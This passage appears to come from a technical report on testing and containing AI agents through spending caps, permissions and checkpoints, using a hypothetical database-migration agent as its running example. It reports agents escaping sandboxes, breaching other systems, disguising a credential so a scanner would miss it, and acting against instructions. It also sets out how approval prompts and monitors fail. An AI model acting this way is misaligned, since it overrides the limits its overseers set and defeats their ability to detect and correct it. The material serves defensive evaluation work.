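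A cap helps more against an agent that keeps its progress, although that agent also poses a higher risk. Halving the number of attempts halves the chance of finishing a two-stage task if each failure erases all progress, but reduces it to a quarter of what it was if the agent keeps completed stages.

Independence fails in the opposite direction when every attempt faces the same obstacle. Epoch's team later gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts at its mathematics problems, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the model solved one problem in six of six attempts and another in four of four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. Someone who didn't know which kind of problem they had would learn a lot from the first attempt and less from each one after it. Similarly, if a network rule has a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake that any attempt would exploit,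 the risk is 0.1% whether the agent makes one attempt or 1,000. A smaller budget hardly reduces that risk, because one attempt is enough to exploit the mistake if it exists.

### What the meter misses

The formulas concern harms that take many attempts. They don't cover a single cheap copy of the customer table. If the agent has access to the table and an open route out, no cap that permits the migration will prevent the copy. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, a design for a system that runs long-lived agents, makes the budget one of several conditions for any action, so having enough money doesn't by itself authorise one. Zhang also doesn't claim that the system can reverse irreversible effects in the outside world, and refunding the cost of the copy would not bring the records back.

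A spending cap does not count some of the resources an agent can use. A script that the agent leaves running on a company server uses no tokens. An account with another provider is billed separately, and a colleague's password may let the agent spend from a different department's budget. The agent's permissions determine whether it can obtain any of these. A time cap can limit the script if the cap ends background processes as well as the agent's own loop.

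### Evidence that achievement depends on budget

In the main run of Epoch's benchmark, each of five models had one attempt per problem, which stopped at $300 or 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and the others solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved 5 across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run. Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so the main run's cap would have prevented them all. However, the later attempts didn't follow a fixed protocol, and the extra spending was large for three more solutions.

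By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions show that failing a capped test in September was weak evidence that a problem was out of reach, though they don't isolate the effect of budget.

The results on computer security are closer to the migration agent's situation. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests run with the security company Irregular. In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

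A later briefing, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured models' 80% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

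At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. The migration agent's $2,000 would pay for about 200 average runs, so a cap that leaves room for ten days of work probably does little to keep a capable agent from carrying out an attack of this kind. Prices per token are also falling, and newer models do more with the same number of tokens, so a cap low enough to stop last year's model may not stop this year's. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in its suite with only 2.5 million tokens.

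More budget doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones, averaging over six models:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
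| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains in software were small partly because typical budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely moved when the budget grew more than 600-fold. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found that longer runs reached a plateau across ten models. UK AISI suggests that extra budget helps most where an agent can check its own work. Attacks on limits seem to fit that description fairly well, since the agent can often tell whether it got past the limit.

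### Matching the test to the deployment

Tests that give an agent a smaller budget than it will have in deployment tend to understate the risk. Red teams will be strongly tempted to economise when a full set of runs costs $600,000. Suppose a red team measures success rates of 4% with $250, 6% with $500 and 8% with $1,000. If each doubling keeps adding two points, the rate at the real $2,000 cap is 10%, and a company that tested only at $250 would report less than half the true rate. The trend could flatten or steepen, so at least some runs should use the full amount.

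Testers can also use runs at the full cap to evaluate lower caps. If they record how much the agent had spent when the forbidden outcome occurred, they can count how many attacks would have succeeded under a $1,000 cap without rerunning the test. This count is less accurate if the agent paces its spending according to its budget. Because of the pricing error, GPT-6 Astra's budget tool showed about $140 left when the model had already spent its real $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model might have behaved differently with the true figure. The test agent should see the same budget messages as the deployed agent.

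A test agent and a deployed agent with the same dollar budget don't always have the same opportunities. A red team may spend weeks finding a route and then give its agent the finished plan, while the deployed agent has to spend its own budget on exploration. In that respect the test can overstate the risk. But a cap on each run doesn't limit total spending if the company starts 20 migrations, and agents that can leave notes for each other may share what they learn. The test budget should then cover the whole group.

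To judge whether the cap held, testers need the total spending the run caused across every account, provider and sub-agent. They should take this total from invoices as well as the meter, to catch errors in the meter. Khan notes that a provider's usage report may be missing when a program cancels a response partway through. Testers should keep tracking spending after the run reaches the ceiling, since workers may still be running and late charges may arrive. They should also record the largest number of workers active at once, the most each could commit between meter updates, and any servers, accounts or credentials the agent used that the meter didn't cover. If the meter reads $1,990 and the invoices total $2,300, the cap has failed, even if the harness refused every charge it should have.

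## Permissions: what the agent can reach

No budget cap will stop the migration agent from making one cheap copy of the customer table, so the company has to rely on permissions to prevent it. A red team testing the permissions tries to find everything the agent can reach, which is usually more than the permission file lists because the agent can act through other services that have their own access.

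### Least privilege and capabilities

The main rule for granting permissions comes from the 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that also described open design. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and attacks, and it leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. The migration agent's permissions don't fully follow the principle, because they don't limit what the agent may read.

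Capability-based security is one way to put the principle into practice. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) traces it to 1966 work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. A capability is a token that names one object, such as a file, and specifies what its holder may do with it. A program can't forge tokens, and it can use only the objects it holds tokens for. More commonly, each object has a list of users who may access it, and the system checks whether the requester is on that list.

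The difference matters when one program acts for another. Suppose the agent can't read the live customer database, but it can ask a build service to run a script, and the build service can read the database. If the database checks only the identity of the build service, the script gets the records. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes it as an intermediary acting with authority that the original requester may not have for that operation. A capability system can avoid the problem if the build service uses only the tokens that arrive with each request, because the agent has no token for the live database to send.

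Classical capability systems rely on each program to protect its own tokens and pass weaker ones to its helpers. Noyan argues that nobody should rely on an AI agent to do this, so a separate service has to hold the credentials and decide which ones the agent gets. Noyan also argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however well it reasons. That is true of the credential itself, but as the build service illustrates, an agent can still benefit from a credential it never sees.

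### The enforcement point

The program that permits or refuses an agent's requests must check every one, be impossible for the agent to alter, and be simple enough for people to inspect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the first two requirements for its reference monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that simplicity is needed because people rarely notice in normal use that access was granted by mistake. Someone has to find the error by inspecting the mechanism, and thorough inspection is practical only if the mechanism is small.

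Testers can check coverage by looking for requests that the database logged but the enforcement point did not. Any such request means there is a way around the check. To test whether the agent can tamper with the enforcement point, the red team can tell the test agent to change its own permissions. In the database example, this would probably succeed at once if the company kept the permission file in the repository that the agent may edit. Simplicity is harder to measure in test runs. One rough method is to give a reviewer the rules and 100 sample requests, ask them to predict each decision, and count the wrong predictions.

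Surapani and colleagues argue that permissions should be checked at every tool call. A company that instead issues a broad credential at the start of a run has approved everything the credential allows before the agent has asked for any of it. But in their review of 89 sources, they identify enforcement during the run and limits on combined access as the field's two main unresolved gaps.

### How narrowly a permission can apply

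The simplest permission covers a whole tool. This works well for a tool that does one thing, such as reading a calendar. But a command line can do almost anything, so permission to use it does little to limit the agent. Internet access has the same problem. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. The permission covered the whole internet, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real targets outside their task. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access.

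A permission can instead apply to a single call and depend on its circumstances. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of the delegated task, the time and session, and evidence of where the request came from. An enforcement point with this information could let the migration agent query the orders table on day three, when it is moving that table, and refuse the same query on day eight, when it doesn't need the table.

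The company can restrict a call's arguments, the values the agent supplies, such as the table to query or the address to send a file to. A list of approved addresses is short, easy to check and closely tied to the harm the company fears. But the restriction works only if the enforcement point and the tool interpret the argument the same way. Claude Code's command rules are weak for this reason, since they can miss a command written in an unusual form.

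The company can also limit the data a call returns. To confirm that a table has moved correctly, the agent may need only row counts and checksums (short values computed from the data, which almost always change if the data changes). It may not need customers' names. Once a name is in the model's input, the agent can rewrite it in many forms, which makes it much harder to catch with a filter that searches outgoing text for names. Returned data can also carry hostile instructions, as in CAISI's hijacking tests.

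When the agent hands work to sub-agents, the company has to decide which permissions they inherit. A sensible rule is to give a sub-agent only permissions its parent holds, and fewer if its task is smaller. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents may bring their own credentials, so starting one can give the parent access it never had. An agent may also gain its user's permissions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around their restrictions and do anything their users were allowed to do. If an agent can do that, a tester needs to examine the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

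Finer permissions require more rules, and more rules are harder to check. A company with 2,000 argument rules may enforce permissions more precisely than one with 20, but it is also more likely to miss a mistake in them. One response is to write fine rules only for tools that can access customer records or send data out, and to withhold as many of the other tools as the job allows.

### A study of task-based permissions

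Companies often give an agent every permission that its role might need. Noyan explains that they accepted the same compromise for employees because choosing permissions for each task was infeasible. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so a program can read each one and choose the permissions before the agent starts.

In September 2026, Noyan evaluated a system that grants a permission only if three components allow it. A fixed ceiling limits which permissions each department may ever use. A classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. Fixed rules forbid certain combinations. The data were 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the minimum it needed from a list of 15 permissions. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

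The study weighted each permission at 3, 2 or 1 points according to risk, for a total of 31. Compared with granting every permission, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. An average task would keep about 22 of the 31 points under the ceilings alone and about 5 with the classifier.

This measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. At Noyan's recommended setting, 21% of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, all of which is above the limit of under 10% that Noyan had committed to in advance. Noyan had also committed to a minimum precision of 0.90 (roughly, the share of granted permissions that were needed), and none of the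 six settings tested met both conditions. In a company that enforced these decisions, the affected tasks would fail or somebody would have to grant the missing access.

Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, as the classifier. At the settings used for the main comparison, Haiku withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 42%. The small classifier's rates were 21% and 23%. Haiku didn't meet both conditions at any setting either. When a limit has to hold against a hostile agent, granting unneeded permissions is the worse error because the agent can use them. A company that mostly worries about unfinished work might reasonably prefer Haiku.

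Permission to read a database, which matters for the migration agent, accounted for a quarter of all the classifier's unneeded grants and about a third of the excess risk. Fixed rules can help with some permissions of this kind. When Noyan modelled a version that used a fixed list of approved cases for external email, the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%, and precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940.

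Even a perfect classifier would leave most of the remaining exposure in place. At the recommended setting, unneeded permissions averaged about half a point per task, so roughly nine tenths of the remaining 5 points came from permissions the tasks needed. If a task legitimately involves reading customer records and sending files to a supplier, task-based scoping will grant both permissions.

Noyan concludes that the classifier doesn't have to become more capable as agents do, because it decides before the agent acts. That seems right when a trusted person writes the task description. But Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if someone manipulates the description. A long-running agent may write these descriptions itself when it assigns work to sub-agents, and a more capable agent could write ones that are better at persuading the classifier. The department ceiling would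 still apply, which is a good reason to keep a simple fixed limit on a model whose decisions nobody can check line by line.

The reported measurements did not involve a hostile agent. They show how much such an agent could reach, but an adversarial test would have to establish what it could do with that access.

### What the migration agent can reach

Besides the test database and the repository, the migration agent would in practice need several supporting services. An invented inventory might look like this:

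| Service the agent may use | What the agent reaches directly | What it may reach through the service |
|---|---|---|
| Test database | Test tables | Backups in storage that other teams share |
| Repository | Code and its history | A build service that runs the code with its own credentials |
| Package store | Approved software packages | Public sites from which the store fetches new packages |
| Logging service | Its own log entries | An outside supplier that stores the logs |
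| Approval queue | Requests for changes | A reviewer who has access to the live system |

The middle column resembles the permission file, but most of the danger is in the right-hand column. The company can't fill that column in from the agent's settings, because it depends on how other teams configured their services. Someone has to ask those teams or test the services. The entries may also change during the ten days even if nobody changes the agent's permissions.

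Drawing the inventory as a diagram helps, with an arrow for every way information can move. Permission to read a table is an arrow from the table to the agent, and permission to write a log entry is an arrow from the agent to the logging service. The logging service's contract with a supplier adds an arrow out of the company. The forbidden outcome is possible only if some chain of arrows leads from the customer table to an outside address. Each arrow may be reasonable when someone approves it, but the last one approved may complete such a chain.

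To rule out the forbidden outcome, the company has to break every chain by removing at least one arrow from each. The arrows out of the customer table are often the best place to start, because every chain uses one of them. If the build service can run its tests on invented customers, the company can remove the service's access to real ones, and then it doesn't matter where the service sends its output. The diagram will lack any arrow that the inventory missed, so an adversarial test is partly a search for missing arrows.

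Checking combinations of permissions one at a time soon becomes impractical. Fifteen permissions make 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. If ten agents have 15 permissions each, the 150 permissions make 11,175 pairs and 551,300 groups of three. Tracing chains outward from the customer table takes much less work.

The combination rules in Noyan's study added no measurable benefit when the classifier was working. When it was bypassed, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure under three departments' ceilings, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Broad permissions are probably part of the reason for these disappointing results. A rule against reading a database and sending external email in the same task would stop a theft of customer records, but it would also stop an employee's agent from emailing a price list to a shop. Noyan concludes that such rules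 need finer permissions and have to operate while the agent is running.

Combinations of permissions are harder to see when they span several agents. Suppose one agent may read customer records and write to a shared folder, and another may read the folder and upload files to a supplier. Neither agent could leak the records alone, and a reviewer who checked one permission file at a time would probably approve both. Surapani and colleagues found that limits on this kind of combined access were lacking. Both agents may also pass if the company tests them separately, so the red team should control both in the same run and give them the same forbidden goal.

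### OpenAI's red-teaming campaign

The best-documented large test of this kind took place in autumn 2026 on the systems OpenAI uses to train its models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company strengthened these systems and used its strongest models to attack them.

Agents in training can use browsers, other computer tools and coding environments, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The tools work on a stored copy of part of the web, and an agent may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists several layers of containment. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

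The red team consisted of teams of agents running on OpenAI's most capable models for cybersecurity work. OpenAI told them to reach the live internet, escape a security boundary, or communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The last objective tests combined permissions, because agents that can exchange messages can pool their access.

The agents met all three objectives. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account, in which agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries. They exploited previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI repaired weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and reported flaws to the software's maintainers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI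 training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that one flaw was in software that many other organisations use. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it because a model in training had escaped.

Indirect access to the internet was a serious problem for OpenAI. After an earlier incident in July, the company had cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. Companies commonly run such services and may not count them among an agent's permissions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI published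 guidelines in late September that recommend attacking every service a model could reach during training.

The campaign is strong evidence that the limits in force when it began would not have contained a determined agent of this ability. The agents got out even though OpenAI had spent months hardening the systems. Few companies could use attackers like these, which were among OpenAI's strongest models and so were probably close in ability to the models the systems had to contain.

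OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from its monitors. There could still be routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that would trigger an alert. An alert helps only if someone acts in time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the activity, and an agent could send a customer table out of a network in much less time than that.

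Outside evidence about the monitors is mixed. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring, with access to internal code, documents and some staff. CNA reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The review covered the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review shows that OpenAI had missed serious gaps in the monitors a few months before the campaign, though not that the monitors were unreliable during it.

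OpenAI chose the objectives, ran the attacks, judged which routes were trivial and decided when its repairs were good enough, all while it had a strong commercial reason to restart training. Its account may still be accurate. The company published findings that reflect badly on its defences, and an outside team would have struggled to match its knowledge of the systems or its supply of capable models. Readers can trust the reported failures almost fully, since OpenAI had little reason to invent them, but somebody else still needs to check the claim that there was no easy hidden route.

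OpenAI says it now attacks the repaired systems continuously. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI also uses the results in its safety cases, the structured arguments for safety that help it decide whether training can go ahead.

The migration company could copy the method by cutting every connection it can and then attacking each service that remains. But it can't rely on the result, because OpenAI tested an environment designed to work without the internet and the migration agent needs live connections.

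### Tests that assume a breach

In August, OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service would not be enough to gain unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. Testers can check a requirement like this by assuming that one layer has already failed and starting the test agent beyond it, for example with the build service's credentials. An attack that starts from the agent's normal position is a poor test because it may never reach the inner defences.

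Suppose the migration company runs 200 attacks from the normal starting position, and the test agent gets past the first layer in four of them. Only those four runs test the second layer. If it holds in all four, the company has learned very little, since a layer that fails half the time would hold in all four runs about 6% of the time. Starting another 200 runs with the agent already past the first layer would test the second layer 200 times.

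The company might then find that the first layer fails in 2% of runs and the second in 10%. The overall risk is the product of the two, 0.2%, only if the failures are unrelated. It could be as high as 2% if one stolen password opens both layers. The testers should therefore look for passwords, software and administrators that the layers share, and keep some runs that start from the normal position.

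*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a UK AISI test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences. A misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines, so the test is better evidence about the inner defences than the outer ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached their goal in every completed run. No security staff or AI system responded to the attack, which made the task easier than it would be at a well-defended company.

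GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, well within the $500 that the migration agent has to spare. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If a company had tested a similar network with Sol, the network would have passed, but that result would no longer hold once the company moved its agent to Astra, even if the permissions stayed the same.

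## Checkpoints: approval, review and rollback

However tightly the company sets permissions, the migration agent needs some access that it could misuse, and the company relies on checkpoints to catch that misuse. A checkpoint helps only if the reviewer recognises a harmful action in time to prevent or undo it, so a red team has to test the timing as well as the reviewer's judgement.

### Five kinds of checkpoint

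| Checkpoint | What the reviewer receives | Who decides | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The proposed action, often as a command | A person | Every earlier step, but not this one |
| Automatic review of each command | The proposed command and part of what led to it | A program, usually another model | Every earlier step, but not this one |
| Review at intervals | A log or summary of the work since the last review | A person or a model | Everything in the log |
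| Pause | An alert about the run | A person or a program | Everything up to the pause, and anything the agent left running may continue |
| Restoring a saved state | An earlier copy of the files or database | Usually a person | Everything, including effects outside the copy |

Approval looks like the strongest of the three checkpoints because the action hasn't happened yet. Its weakness is often that the person sees too little of what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Some products also let the person change the request. According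 to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets the person alter the details of an action or add context before it runs.

Automatic review replaces most of these prompts with a program, and trusted monitoring and resampling can work at the same point. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is a classifier built on another model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, but the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel, or made it up. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program hands over to a person,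 or ends the run if nobody is available.

### Exposure between reviews

If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and is reviewed every four hours, it takes 800 actions between reviews. If it does something harmful at a random moment, the next review is two hours away on average, so it can take another 400 actions before then. An agent that can predict when reviews happen can start just after one and take 800 actions before the next.

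More frequent reviews reduce this exposure but take more of people's time. At ten seconds per action, a person would need about two hours and 13 minutes to read 800 actions, so one full-time reviewer couldn't keep up with two agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can be present long before any failure reveals it. People start to trust the agent's output, stop forming their own view of the work, and may eventually lose the skill to judge it.

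A model can review more often. For its most advanced training runs and its staff's use of Codex, OpenAI has a model check the agent's recent work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, The reason is probably that a turn can last a long time when an agent works alone. At 30-minute intervals, the migration agent would take 100 actions between reviews.

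### One real alarm in 112

Suppose an automatic reviewer checks 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 9 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones (1% of 99,990). Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, even though the reviewer correctly passes 99% of harmless actions.

Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only one real flag, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 false ones, leaving roughly one flag in 12 real. Anthropic's classifier has a slower second stage to reduce false alarms. It cut wrong blocks from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but also let more dangerous actions through.

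Whether 1,009 flags are too many depends on how fast they arrive. The migration agent would need 500 hours to take 100,000 actions, so its reviewer would get about two flags an hour and could look into each one properly. If the company ran 20 such agents, the same reviewer would get a flag every 90 seconds.

### What people do with approval prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post gave 93%. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve, so these figures alone don't show that users are careless. Users reject plans more often, turning down 39% of those the agent presents for approval, but they may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they have safety concerns.

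A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks, and the vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

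The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake, so people at work may do better. Anthropic published the figures to support making auto mode the default, which is a reason to treat the comparison with some caution. Still, the human catch rate would have to be several times higher before a company could rely on it. If people reviewing the 1,009 flags caught harmful actions at the same rate as these testers, they would stop about one of the nine.

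Sending people fewer flags can therefore make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that the safest rate is lower than referring every action, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose the company forwarded only the 100 most suspicious of its 1,009 flags, including seven of the nine harmful actions. A reviewer with enough time to catch 60% of those seven would stop about four, compared with one from the full list.

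But a shorter list doesn't guarantee careful reading. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. Under this design, 148 actions that went beyond the task still ran, and participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt. These participants saw fewer prompts for such actions than those under the other designs, but approved more of them.

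The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reviewing the information in prompts because of time pressure, tiredness or too much detail. A company therefore shouldn't treat a rising approval rate as a sign that its agent has earned more trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, because those who no longer ask have probably stopped reviewing. It also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing approvers who don't benefit from the approval. In the database example, that would rule out the engineer whose deadline depends on the migration.

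### What a rollback can't restore

Restoring a saved state replaces the current files or tables with earlier copies. If the agent ruins the test database on day five, the company can restore the copy from day four and lose a day's work. But a message the agent has sent is on somebody else's computer, and the company can't remove it by changing its own disks. A payment may come back if the recipient or the bank cooperates, though the company can't force either to. If a customer record leaks, nobody can make an outsider forget it or prove that every copy was deleted.

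OpenAI had a mild version of this problem with a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a public post, and got out of its sandbox to make one. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one from a Claude model that another company was evaluating. The post contained only a training technique, but customer records could have spread in the same way.

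Restoring files may not undo the harm an agent has done. If the agent plants a harmful script on day two and the company notices on day eight, restoring the copy from day seven brings the script back. The company would need older copies, stored where the agent can't change them, and some way to work out when the agent planted the script.

A checkpoint therefore has to come before any action the company can't undo, while the company can often review reversible work afterwards. Claude Code's auto mode partly follows this rule. The agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions, but the classifier examines web requests and most shell commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

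By this standard, the migration company should add a check on data that leaves its network, since its existing approval covers only changes to the live system, many of which the company could reverse. It could also hold outgoing files in a queue until the next four-hourly review has finished, so that the review has a chance to stop a leak. That delay may be acceptable for a weekly report to a supplier, but not for a web request that the agent needs answered at once.

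*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. That would help people focus on actions where a mistake would be permanent. But an easily reversible action can enable an irreversible one, and a prompt about the first may not reveal the second.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

In July 2026, OpenAI described how a model built to work alone for very long periods had exposed this weakness of step-by-step review. During limited internal use, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation system. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the first attempt. The model then disguised the credential, and said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it did this so the scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI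 concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve.

The migration agent could do something similar with ordinary steps. It might export a customer table to check it, compress the export, add the file to a software package and ask the build service to publish the package. A reviewer who saw only the last request would take it for a routine publication.

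OpenAI paused access to its model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user still makes the final decision, and would eventually approve alerts reflexively, as with permission prompts, if many were false. Because the monitor looks for patterns across the whole trajectory, it may detect a problem only after several steps. In the migration example, that is soon enough if the alarm comes before the package is published, so the company should check each publication together with the steps that led to it.

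Refusing a single action may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial, and they do so even when the person objected to the goal and not just the route.

OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It did not report the number of cases or a catch rate. It acknowledged that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, partly by chance and partly because the replay does not perfectly reconstruct the original environment. A replay in which the model behaves well is no evidence that the monitor works, so a useful catch rate would count only the runs in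 which the misbehaviour recurred. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

The severity ratings are open to question too. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other OpenAI employees. In another, it ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. Neither case did much damage, but if the ratings depend on damage, they make the monitor look better than it is because the model's attempts happened to fail.

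OpenAI later found a related mistake in how it interpreted alerts. In September, it reviewed cases in which agents had reached outside services through a gap in its network filtering. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system had not assigned all of these cases the expected severity. Some alerts had counted as failed attempts because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, although its requests had already left the closed environment. For a company worried about customer records, the harm occurs when the request leaves the network, regardless of the response.

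In October, OpenAI described another replay, of the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the expanded monitoring in the replay raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would be ample warning, but OpenAI again ran the test itself, on a case it knew well.

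### Stopping a run in time

The 30-minute rule that OpenAI described in August 2026 applies to likely violations of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule first applied to training and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and later to all use of Astra models with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

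The rule is useful because it requires staff to stop the run if they are still unsure after half an hour, whereas many organisations would let it continue until someone had proof of harm. But the migration company couldn't apply the rule to every flag. If each of its 1,000 false flags paused the agent for half an hour, the pauses would total 500 hours, as long as the work itself. The company would have to reserve the rule for the most serious alerts, as OpenAI does, and a harmful action rated too low in severity wouldn't trigger it.

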